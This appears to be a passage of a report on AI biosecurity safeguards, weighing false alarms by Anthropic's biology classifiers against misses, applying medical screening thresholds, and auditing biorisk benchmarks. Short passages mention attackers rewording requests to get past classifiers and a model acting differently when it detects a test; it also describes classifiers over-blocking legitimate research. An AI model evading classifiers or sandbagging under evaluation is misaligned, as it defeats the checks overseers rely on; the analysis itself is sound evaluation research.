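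If Anthropic had only made the old classifier more lenient, misses would probably have risen. But the company retrained it and believes the new version is better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. If so, false alarms could fall without an increase in misses. Running both versions on the same dangerous requests and publishing the two miss rates would show whether misses rose.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive also leaves out many of the people affected by false alarms. Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content outside the restricted topics. Virology is a restricted topic, so a classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question is working as intended, and the false alarm isn't counted. As of September 2026, the company's help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. By Anthropic's definition,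 that rate could be low even if most of the research questions the classifier blocks are harmless.

### Ten malicious requests in a million

Malicious biology requests may be much rarer than 100 in a million. If only ten in a million are malicious, a filter with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9.9 of them on average. It still stops about 10,000 innocent requests, or about 1,000 for every malicious one it catches.

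Nobody knows what share of requests are malicious, and ten in a million may be too high. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges, though contractors are not typical users. If one request in a million were malicious, the same filter would stop about 10,000 innocent requests for each malicious one.

If the filter's sensitivity rose from 99% to 100%, it would catch one more malicious request in every ten million requests and still raise just as many false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare about 90,000 innocent requests in the same ten million.

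Fable 5's classifier blocked requests much more broadly than this hypothetical filter. If it originally blocked nearly all of a million biology requests, an 85% reduction would still leave about 150,000 blocked, 15 times as many as in the example. Many of those would be research questions that Anthropic intends to block.

A user is more likely to meet a false alarm over a long piece of work. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per request, someone who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. Needing many requests can also make an attacker more likely to be caught. If a filter catches only half of dangerous requests, an attacker who needs ten separate answers has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all. A developer could therefore accept lower sensitivity on each request in return for far fewer false alarms.

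Both calculations optimistically assume that the filter's errors are independent. An attacker who gets one request through can send more like it, so the filter may miss all ten. It may also block an honest virologist every time, because the same vocabulary can trigger it in each request.

### What researchers lose

In the summer of 2026, Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, asked a team of Claude agents to check every claim and statistic in his review of how tests of AI models relate to real biological risk. He gave them the draft and his library of papers. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reports that this worked well until the subject matter began to trigger refusals. Nearly every model he tried refused, so he gave up and reread the review to check it himself.

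This is only one person's account, and he does not say how much time he lost. But it is easy to see why the models' safeguards reacted to his task, which was to compare a manuscript with the papers it cited. An automated check of hundreds of papers makes many requests, and in this field most of them mention dangerous subjects. On Fable 5, the classifiers also check files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything sensitive. According to the exam test's write-up, one blocked request can halt a whole job when several agents are working together.

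Anthropic's trials give some idea of how much the strongest models could help biologists. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI expert and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic reports that expert graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Fable 5's classifiers send requests for this kind of defensive research elsewhere.

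In a later trial that included laboratory tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing binders is an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the model's designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%.

These results overstate the loss from falling back to a weaker model, because they compare the strongest model with ordinary practice rather than with the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, one set of August results came from Mythos and Opus models together, and Opus was already available to everyone. The graders also based their estimate of 40 to 95 days on written plans, without a comparison group that worked without AI.

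The evidence is much better on how often safeguards block people than on what the blocks do to them.

| Who pays | What testers or developers have measured | What rests on argument or single cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and students | Exam questions blocked at launch, and the size of the August cut | Harm to health or learning from weaker answers |
| Biologists and biodefence researchers | Near-total blocking of biology questions at launch | Slower research, later treatments, and work abandoned or done by hand |
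| Developers | Lower scores and rankings on science benchmarks | Lost customers, and the weeks or months of delay that Anthropic says it avoided |
| The public | Nothing in the Fable 5 figures | Users moving to models with fewer safeguards |

Some critics expect the harm to science to be large. At the Fable 5 launch, Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". He was mainly objecting to limits on AI development, but his argument applies to biology too. It is a forecast that the benchmark results cannot confirm.

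The argument about users moving elsewhere has at least one real example, the covert platform in Anthropic's September threat report, but one platform doesn't show how common this is. Switching models doesn't make an honest biologist more dangerous, but the public loses if the switch sends money and users to developers with weaker safeguards, or if an attacker moves to a service that nobody monitors.

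### Cheaper precautions

Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms without dropping their safeguards, most simply by falling back to another model instead of refusing. On GPQA Diamond, the score was 55.56% when refusals counted as failures and 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. Longer tasks suffer more, even with a fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over, though the second group of tasks may also have been harder.

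When a false alarm sends a request to a fallback model, the user loses more if the best model is far more capable than the fallback. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured scores of 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5, so a user whose request went to Opus 5 lost nothing on that kind of work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, even with Opus models handling any tasks its safeguards blocked. The test covers science in general, so the gap in biology may be different.

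Users also need to know when a fallback has happened. Testers using the coding tool Claude Code had to search a separate log to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5's original limits on AI development were worse, because users weren't told that the limits weakened the model's answers. After an outcry, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about a day of launch and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

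False alarms also cost some users money. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers stop before the model produces any output, a policy it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. If the request then goes to Opus, Anthropic charges separately for that answer but credits part of the extra cost.

Narrower categories spare the most people, as the August revision did, but they take weeks of expert work and are hardest to define for the research that most needs them. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can allow such work because of its stated purpose, as Anthropic's classifiers did with the smallpox-family grant application, but an attacker can state the same purpose. Schoolwork and medical questions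 are much easier to separate from weapons work, which helps explain why people asking about them gained from the revision and professional biologists did not.

Vetted access is the main remedy for professionals whose work is blocked, and its main drawback so far has been delay. Anthropic announced plans for a biology programme when it launched Fable 5 in June, but in August its most capable model still blocked life-science research and scientists were waiting for access. The company reported its first participants in September, about three months after launch. It had built the programme with the US government, and at first only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

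Vetting also tends to favour large institutions. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. A drug company has staff who can handle such an application, but a three-person start-up may not, and an independent researcher may have no institution to apply through.

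Cheaper subscriptions do not solve this. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan open only to laboratories whose lead researcher works at an academic or non-profit institution, so small companies do not qualify. When Anthropic announced the plan in late August, members still faced the limits on biology and chemistry.

In principle, vetting addresses the base-rate problem directly. If it keeps out nine in ten attackers and admits most honest scientists, malicious requests become much rarer among approved users, and a lighter filter makes sense for them. But any attacker who gets in has a stronger model and faces weaker safeguards, so wrongly admitting one could do more harm than missing a single malicious request. Credentials are also a poor guide to intent, since the scientists in the threat report would have looked much like other applicants. Limiting access to one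 country is a cruder check that excludes every honest laboratory elsewhere.

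## Turning the two costs into a cut-off

An evaluator has to weigh deaths that may never happen against research that slows down now. Nobody can put an exact value on either harm, but setting a cut-off requires only the ratio between them. Medical researchers worked out how to set a cut-off from such a ratio in the 1970s, for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might not be ill.

### The rule

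Let *p* be the probability that a model is hazardous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Restricting the model is an error only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of restricting it is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Releasing it normally is an error only if it is hazardous, so the expected cost of releasing it is *p* × *M*. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

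and a little algebra turns this into

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The fraction on the right is the cut-off. It is 50% if the two errors cost the same, 10% if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and about 1% if a miss costs a hundred times as much.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975 and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the fraction above. Many doctors apply the rule intuitively. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because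 malaria can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

*M* covers only the harm that restrictions would prevent. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack and the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, the drug is worth giving to people whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, a developer with weak safeguards faces a higher cut-off for using them, because they prevent less harm for the same amount of lost work. The higher cut-off doesn't justify less caution, since the developer can also withhold the model.

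The chance of an attack should enter the calculation only once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers use capability as a proxy for risk instead of stating how likely and how severe the harm would be. If "hazardous" means that a model has crossed a capability threshold, then *p* is the probability that it has crossed it, and the chance that someone will use the capability to kill people belongs in *M*. Righetti's figure of roughly $100 billion a year for a complete miss already accounts for how rarely anyone attempts such an attack. An evaluator who also lowered *p* because attacks are rare would count their rarity twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about similar double counting when the outcome a treatment should prevent is also part of the definition of the disease.

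### One test and three cost ratios

Suppose that before any testing, an evaluator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being hazardous. The evaluator has one test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. These numbers are invented. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be hazardous.

| Test result | Hazardous models | Harmless models | Total | Share that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
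| Positive | 80 | 270 | 350 | 23% |
| Negative | 20 | 630 | 650 | 3.1% |

A positive result therefore raises the probability of hazard from 10% to about 23%, and a negative result lowers it to about 3.1%. The evaluator's next step should depend on the cost ratio.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%. Without the test, the evaluator would restrict the model, because 10% is just above the cut-off. The evaluator would keep that decision after a positive result and reverse it after a negative one.

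If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. The probability of hazard is 3.1% even after a negative result, so the evaluator should restrict the model whatever the result. If a miss is only three times as bad, the cut-off is 25%. The probability is below that even after a positive result, so the evaluator should release the model whatever the result.

The test can change the decision only if the ratio lies between about 3.4 (270 divided by 80) and 31.5 (630 divided by 20). An evaluator who is sure that a miss is more than 32 times as costly as a false alarm doesn't need a more exact figure to know that this test can't change the decision.

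At 50 to 1, the test would be useful only if its sensitivity rose above about 87%, with specificity still at 70%. Fewer than 13 of the 100 hazardous models would then test negative, and clearing them would do less harm than restricting the 630 harmless models that also tested negative. Improving specificity alone would not be enough, because even if the test never flagged a harmless model, 20 of its 920 negatives would be hazardous, and that 2.2% is still above the cut-off. So when misses are very harmful, an evaluator who wants to be able to clear models should first work on catching more of the hazardous ones.

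*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to AI models to calculate how strong a negative result has to be. In the example, at 50 to 1, a negative result would have to be at most 0.18 times as likely from a hazardous model as from a harmless one. The ratio for this test is 0.29 (20% divided by 70%), so its negative result is too weak.

Existing test sets can be too small to provide evidence as strong as the cut-off requires. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator tests whether the model gives harmful answers at some unacceptable rate or at half that rate. If the unacceptable rate is one answer in 100, 915 test prompts without a harmful answer are enough to justify release. If it is one in 10,000, the regulator needs about 92,000.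 The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on it can justify release when the unacceptable rate is fairly high, but not when it is very low.

### When a test is worth running

A test is worth running to inform a decision only if at least one possible result would change that decision. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper applies this principle by adding two thresholds, one on each side of the original, and the doctor should test only between them. Below the lower, "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the upper, "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat at once, because even a negative result would not justify waiting.

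*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to derive both thresholds from the original one and the test's accuracy. For the example test, ignoring the cost of running it, the two thresholds are as follows.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cut-off | Test only if the starting probability is between |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25% | 11% and 54% |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 3.6% and 26% |
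| 50 times | 2.0% | 0.7% and 6.5% |

At 50 to 1, the starting probability of 10% is too high for the test result to change the decision. The same sometimes happens in public health. Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), a guide written for the World Health Organization, notes that where nearly everyone has intestinal worms, it may be best to treat the whole population and save the cost of confirming an almost certain diagnosis. For the same reason, Anthropic spends less time assessing a model that already has the matching safeguards.

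Wilson and Jungner's guide also contains ten principles for judging a screening programme. Among other things, the disease should be an important problem, the test should be suitable, the cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending, and screening should continue over time instead of happening once. They thought the ability to treat the disease was perhaps the most important criterion. In at least one survey, patients whose lung cancer was found early by mass X-rays survived little better, if at all, than patients who went to a doctor with symptoms. Likewise, testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is pointless if the developer has no safeguards that work and would release the model anyway.

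AI developers do worst on the principle that there should be an agreed policy on whom to treat. Their capability thresholds have no set pass marks, so a developer can run a test without having decided which results would lead it to add safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends identifying the decision first, then the threat, then the abilities the threat requires, and finally the level at which those abilities become dangerous. An evaluator who followed this advice would sometimes find that no result could change the decision, and so avoid paying for the test.

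A test that cannot change the current decision may still be worth running. Its score may help the developer design classifiers or give the next model's evaluators a baseline. Two tests together can also change a decision that neither could change alone. But a developer that has already decided to release or restrict a model should not present a test that could not change that decision as the reason for it.

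### The trade-off curve

Most tests produce a score, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off for a positive result. Changing the cut-off changes the test's sensitivity and specificity. Wilson and Jungner illustrate this with a blood test for anaemia in 100 people, 20 of whom are anaemic. If the test flags everyone whose haemoglobin is below 10 grams per 100 millilitres, it finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags two healthy people. If it flags everyone below 12 grams, it finds 19 and wrongly flags ten. The higher cut-off finds four more cases but also raises eight more false alarms, so it is better if missing a case is more than twice as bad as raising a false alarm.

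Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain this trade-off with a graph called an ROC curve. The vertical axis shows the share of true cases that the test catches, and the horizontal axis shows the share of healthy people it flags by mistake. Each point on the curve is one possible setting, from very strict at the bottom left, where the test flags almost nobody, to very lenient at the top right, where it flags almost everybody. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the clearest cases are easy to catch and the last few look much like healthy people.

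The area under the curve measures the test's accuracy, from 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. Moving along the curve trades one error for the other, while a more accurate test lifts the whole curve and can reduce both. In one mammography study that Swets and colleagues describe, the area rose from 0.81 to 0.87 when general radiologists used a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they could then find 80% of the cancers instead of 67%.

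Swets and colleagues also give a formula for the best point on the curve. If a correct decision counts as costing nothing, it is the point where the slope equals

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*)

The slope is how many percentage points of sensitivity the evaluator gains by accepting one more percentage point of false alarms. In the worked example, (1 − *p*) / *p* is 9, so the best slope is 0.9 if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm and 0.18 if it costs 50 times as much. Swets and colleagues report that settings in practice range from a slope of about 5 (strict) to about 0.2 (lenient). An evaluator who thinks a miss costs 50 times as much should therefore use a slightly more lenient setting than most diagnosticians do.

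The best cut-off depends on the base rate as well as on the costs. Swets and colleagues describe a radiologist who calls women back when the probability of cancer is at least 5%, then lowers the cut-off to 2%. The change catches 15 more of every 100 cancers but also calls back 30 more of every 100 healthy women. That is about 200 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found if one woman in 100 has cancer, but only 18 if one in ten does.

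Lowering the score that counts as positive can also let the evaluator use the test in the worked example to clear models. Suppose that hazardous and harmless models both have bell-shaped distributions of scores, equally wide but with different averages. If the evaluator lowered the positive score until the test caught 95% of hazardous models, its specificity would fall from 70% to about 39%. The test would then flag most harmless models, but a negative result would leave only a 1.4% probability of hazard, which is below the 2% cut-off. At 50 to 1, the evaluator could clear a model on this result, but could never do so with the original setting.

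### Net benefit

The trade-off curve does not show directly whether following a test is better than ignoring it. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a measure called net benefit for this purpose. It counts the true cases that a test catches and subtracts the false alarms after converting them into the same unit:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *F*/*M*

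Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit with the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert the cost of the wine into dollars before subtracting it from sales. Here, *F*/*M* is the exchange rate between false alarms and hits. At ten false alarms to one hit, the 270 false alarms in the example are worth 27 hits. Subtracting those from the 80 real hits leaves a net benefit of 53 per 1,000 models, so the test is as useful as one that caught 53 hazardous models and raised no false alarms.

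The table gives the net benefit of four policies for the same 1,000 models, with the best policy for each ratio in bold.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Release every model | Follow the test (80% sensitivity, 70% specificity) | Follow it with the lower bar (95%, 39%) | Restrict every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | **0** | −10 | −88 | −200 |
| 10 times | 0 | **53** | 40 | 10 |
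| 50 times | 0 | 75 | **84** | 82 |

The original cut-off is right if missing a hazardous model is ten times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If it is 50 times as bad, restricting every model is better than using the test at that cut-off, but lowering the cut-off makes the test slightly better than restricting everything. The lower cut-off catches two more hazardous models per 1,000, which at 50 to 1 is equivalent to sparing about 100 harmless models from restriction.

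Evaluators can also use these figures to decide how much to pay for a test. At 10 to 1, following the test instead of restricting every model saves an average of 43% of the cost of a false alarm per model. At 50 to 1, the test with the lower bar saves about 10%. If a false alarm wasted $50 million, the test would be worth up to about $21 million per model at 10 to 1 and $5 million at 50 to 1. A benchmark would easily be worth its price at either ratio. An uplift trial costing several million dollars might not be worth it at 50 to 1, unless it was more accurate than this test.

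Vickers and Elkin recommend plotting net benefit over a range of cut-offs, because people who use the same test may weigh the errors differently. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues stop the graph at 20%, because they think it would be unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy. AI evaluators could also publish net benefit over a range. In the example, someone who thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 25 times as bad would both follow the test.

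### Ten spies among 10,000 staff

Sometimes every cut-off for a test is bad. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council's review of lie-detector screening for staff at government nuclear laboratories, describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It uses a polygraph accuracy of 0.90, measured as the area under the curve. This is higher than the council thought a real polygraph could achieve, and higher than the accuracy of the test in the worked example, about 0.83.

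| Setting | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the lenient setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the strict setting, the share rises to about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies keep their access. The council called this "an unacceptable choice" and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for screening.

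The cost ratio still determines which setting is less bad. Switching from strict to lenient catches six more spies and puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion, or about 260 for each additional spy. The lenient setting is better if missing a spy is more than 260 times as bad as wrongly suspecting a loyal employee, but it is not necessarily acceptable. An agency that investigated 1,600 people to find eight spies might lose many of its best scientists, and two spies who had passed the test would still be at work.

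The council noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests. When they do, either the test is much more accurate than a polygraph or they can follow a positive result with a better test, even if it is more invasive or expensive. Because the polygraph has no such follow-up, the council advised agencies that used it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against an employee. The Energy Department later cut the number of employees it screened from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

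The polygraph example applies most directly to classifiers that screen user requests, because dangerous requests are at least as rare as the spies in that example. A classifier that blocks requests automatically acts on the first positive result, without the follow-up that the council wanted. The outlook is better for evaluations of whole models, because the chance that a leading model is hazardous is far higher than one in 1,000, and an evaluator can follow a worrying benchmark score with expert red-teaming or an uplift trial.

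### Where the comparison with screening fails

Medical screening deals with thousands of people, so errors in individual cases average out, but a leading developer makes only a handful of release decisions a year. The cut-off formula gives the lowest expected cost, but a developer that follows it could still make one catastrophic mistake that no number of good decisions would offset. People unwilling to accept that risk will want a cut-off below *F*/(*F* + *M*), or a higher value for *M*, which also lowers the cut-off. With so few models to test, a developer can spend weeks on each one, whereas Wilson and Jungner wanted screening tests to be quick and cheap because so many people have to take them.

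The lack of confirmed outcomes is a more serious problem. Swets and colleagues rate medicine as good at establishing the truth about each case, because surgeons and pathologists can examine the tissue. They rate lie detection as poor, because courts make mistakes and even confessions can be false. AI evaluation is worse off than either, because evaluators have no confirmed cases for whole models.

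As a partial substitute, Kaur proposes running the test on a reference model known to have the ability and measuring how often the test detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models, but almost none report the detection rate. Measuring how often a test flags an acceptable model is harder still. Kaur illustrates why both rates matter with a red-teaming method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models. If it also succeeds against 90% of safe ones, its failure to break a particular model is no evidence of safety.

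Evaluators can also overestimate a test's accuracy. Swets and colleagues warn against letting the test under study help decide what the truth was, since the test is then judged partly against its own results. A developer does this if it classes a model as hazardous because of a benchmark score and later counts that model as a correct result for the benchmark. If this made the sensitivity in the worked example look like 80% when it was really 60%, a negative result would leave a 6% chance of hazard, about twice what the evaluator believed.

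People also disagree about the costs, as they do in medicine. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have no agreed method for finding a doctor's treatment threshold, despite several attempts. But a patient who refuses a biopsy bears the consequences of both errors, so has a good claim to decide how to weigh them. With AI models, biologists bear the consequences of most false alarms and the general public would bear those of a miss, while the developer that sets the cut-off earns money from a wider release. No single person's preference therefore settles the ratio, and the developer's preference most needs checking.

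Finally, unlike a tumour being X-rayed, a person or an AI model may change its behaviour in response to a test. The National Research Council worried that a trained spy could beat the polygraph by deliberately altering the bodily signs it measures, and that the most dangerous people would have the most reason to learn how. Attackers can likewise reword their requests until a classifier lets them through, so the classifier may be much less sensitive to their requests than to ordinary test questions. A model may cause a similar problem if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Kaur points out that the detection rate measured on a reference model would then be too high for the model under evaluation, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

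Screening also assumes a choice between two actions, but developers have several. Swets and colleagues suggest using more than one threshold in such cases. Suppose that releasing a hazardous model without safeguards does 50 units of harm. Using classifiers causes a loss of one unit of work and prevents 90% of the harm, while withholding the model causes a loss of five units and prevents all of the harm. Normal release then has the lowest expected loss if the probability that the model is hazardous is below about 2%. Classifiers are best between 2% and 80%, and withholding is best above 80%. In the worked example, the probabilities after a positive and a negative result both fall in the middle range, so the developer would use classifiers either way. If the classifiers prevented only half of the harm, the middle range would run from 4% to 16%. A negative result would then lead to normal release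 and a positive one to withholding.

### Are the numbers invented?

One objection to this calculation is that its inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured the probability that a model is hazardous, the accuracy of most tests or the ratio of the costs, and putting guesses into a formula can make a verdict look more scientific than it is. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that even in medicine the threshold model has not been widely used, because the thresholds it produces often seem implausibly far from what doctors do.

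The usual reply is that people who refuse to name a ratio still act on one. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. That doctor has a cut-off of 10% and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if the doctor has never calculated the ratio. They argue that without some threshold, nobody could use a predicted risk of 40% to make a decision, because nobody would know whether that was high or low.

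The same division works for decisions about AI models. A developer that restricts a model it thinks has a 5% chance of being hazardous is treating a miss as at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it releases the model instead, it is treating a miss as at most 19 times as bad. When Anthropic adds safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the ratio depends on what probability "cannot rule out" means. If it means a 1% chance, Anthropic is treating a miss as at least 99 times as bad.

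This reply shows that a ratio is unavoidable, but not that developers have thought through the ratio their decisions imply. A developer may restrict a model because of a regulator or a competitor, without having weighed the two errors. Most developers also publish no probability, so outsiders cannot calculate the implied ratio. If developers published both the probability and the ratio, critics could at least say which one they reject.

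The ratio often does not have to be precise. In the worked example, every value above 31.5 leads to the same decision. The starting probability can be just as important and harder to agree on. Suppose two evaluators agree on a ratio of 50 to 1 and on the accuracy of the original test. The one who starts at 10% should restrict the model whatever the test shows, while the one who starts at 5% should clear it after a negative result, because the probability of hazard would fall to 1.5%.

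## Checking test scores for errors in each direction

A test can support a cut-off only if its scores reflect what a model can do, but scores also depend on how the test is written, run and marked. Errors that raise scores lead to false alarms, and errors that lower them lead to misses, so evaluators need to know the direction of each error.

SecureBio lists seven ways evaluations go wrong: developers game the test, testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, answers leak into training data, questions measure the wrong thing, a model's usefulness jumps at a point the scores did not predict, secrecy keeps outsiders from checking, and models become too capable for the test to measure. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that what a result means depends on how the test was designed, run, scored and documented, and that testers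 often leave these choices unstated.

### Leaked answers

A model that saw a test's answers during training can recall them instead of working them out. Its score goes up, but it would do no better on a new problem.

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on six computing tasks about analysing and engineering pathogens. The tasks were supposed to require specialist software and long chains of reasoning, but Anthropic found that models could get very high scores on some of them by searching the literature or recalling material from training.

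On four of the six tasks, every model still scored clearly below the level that would have worried Anthropic. A leak can only raise a score, so it would not change the conclusion for those four. The other two are harder to interpret. On one of them, half of the answers from the two Claude 4 models scored above the lower of the two thresholds that Anthropic's partners had set, and the models may have recalled some of those answers.

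Whether recall counts as an error depends on the threshold. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which require original research, so recalling a published paper is weak evidence that a model has reached it. CB-1 concerns known weapons, and finding and explaining published work is part of the help that worries evaluators. If a model has memorised the test's answer key, its score is misleading for both thresholds.

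The best protection is to use unpublished material, which is why the sequences in Anthropic's RNA task are unpublished. OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

But fresh material is scarce, and small tests are imprecise. If a model correctly predicted the results of 14 of 21 experiments, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 85%.

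For larger tests, developers can keep some questions private and compare scores on the private and public parts. A much higher score on the public part suggests a leak. They can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the test files. If a model can reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data.

### Multiple-choice questions

On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing gets 25% on average by guessing, and someone who can rule out two wrong options each time gets 50%. Models can also learn how test writers tend to phrase right and wrong answers. Guessing, elimination and familiarity with phrasing all raise scores without adding any laboratory skill.

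Much of the published evidence could have this problem. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

One of the most common question sets was LAB-Bench, which covers general laboratory biology. In one part, the model must find an error that the question writers added to a published protocol. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make in the lab. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

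Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three of the four LAB-Bench tasks that Anthropic used. When biodefence specialists questioned the model at length, it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The multiple-choice scores did not reveal these errors, though the format may not explain the whole difference, since the specialists also asked about harder topics.

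As a simple check, testers can hide the question and show the model only the answer options. If the model still does better than chance, it is getting some answers from the options alone. Testers can also remove the options and ask for a written answer, although someone then has to grade it.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) makes guessing correctly much harder. Each question has several statements, and in the version Anthropic uses, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess would succeed one time in 32.

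### Weak human baselines

Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the VCT in Anthropic's testing. Experts averaged 0.221 on questions in their own specialities, with internet access. The model's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it knows two and a half times as much virology as they do.

The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the model's lead over experts. Suppose that every question has five statements and that a person or model judges each one independently. An expert who judges 74% of the statements correctly then gets 22% of the questions right, and a model that judges 89% of the statements correctly gets 56%. The model leads by 15 percentage points when each statement is scored separately, but by 34 when only fully correct questions count.

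Baselines also depend on how much time the experts had, what tools they used and how hard they tried. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave biologists up to five hours for each of three tasks and paid them $200 per task. The experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20%. On each task, every AI model with a score beat the median expert.

Liu and colleagues suspect that their experts could have done better. Each task was a programming problem, a format that suits AI models, whereas a biologist would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand. Some experts lost marks through coding mistakes. The researchers also think some experts would have spent more time checking their work if they had received early feedback.

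A weak human baseline makes a model look closer to expert level than it is, which encourages false alarms. To guard against this, testers can let experts use their usual tools, pay them for results and see whether extra time raises their scores. They should also report how the best experts did. For example, Anthropic's RNA task compares models with both the 75th percentile of its 57 human participants and the top performer.

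The people and the model also need to answer the same questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's VCT score on only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need images, and correctly compares it with the experts' 21.1% on the same subset. Comparing Beam's score with Mythos 5's 0.56 would be a mistake, because Anthropic's version of the test includes images.

### Knowledge and practical ability

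An evaluator can measure a model's knowledge accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge that doesn't show whether anyone could carry out an attack from start to finish.

Ho and Berg nevertheless think that the VCT is much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP, a set of textbook-like questions on hazardous subjects. The VCT covers tacit knowledge that would matter in practice, and its questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web. They still consider a high score ambiguous, because such benchmarks don't test hands-on skill or account for access to equipment.

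Claude Opus 4's results show this ambiguity. It scored above the expert average on the VCT, but in Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, every participant who used it still wrote a plan with critical failures.

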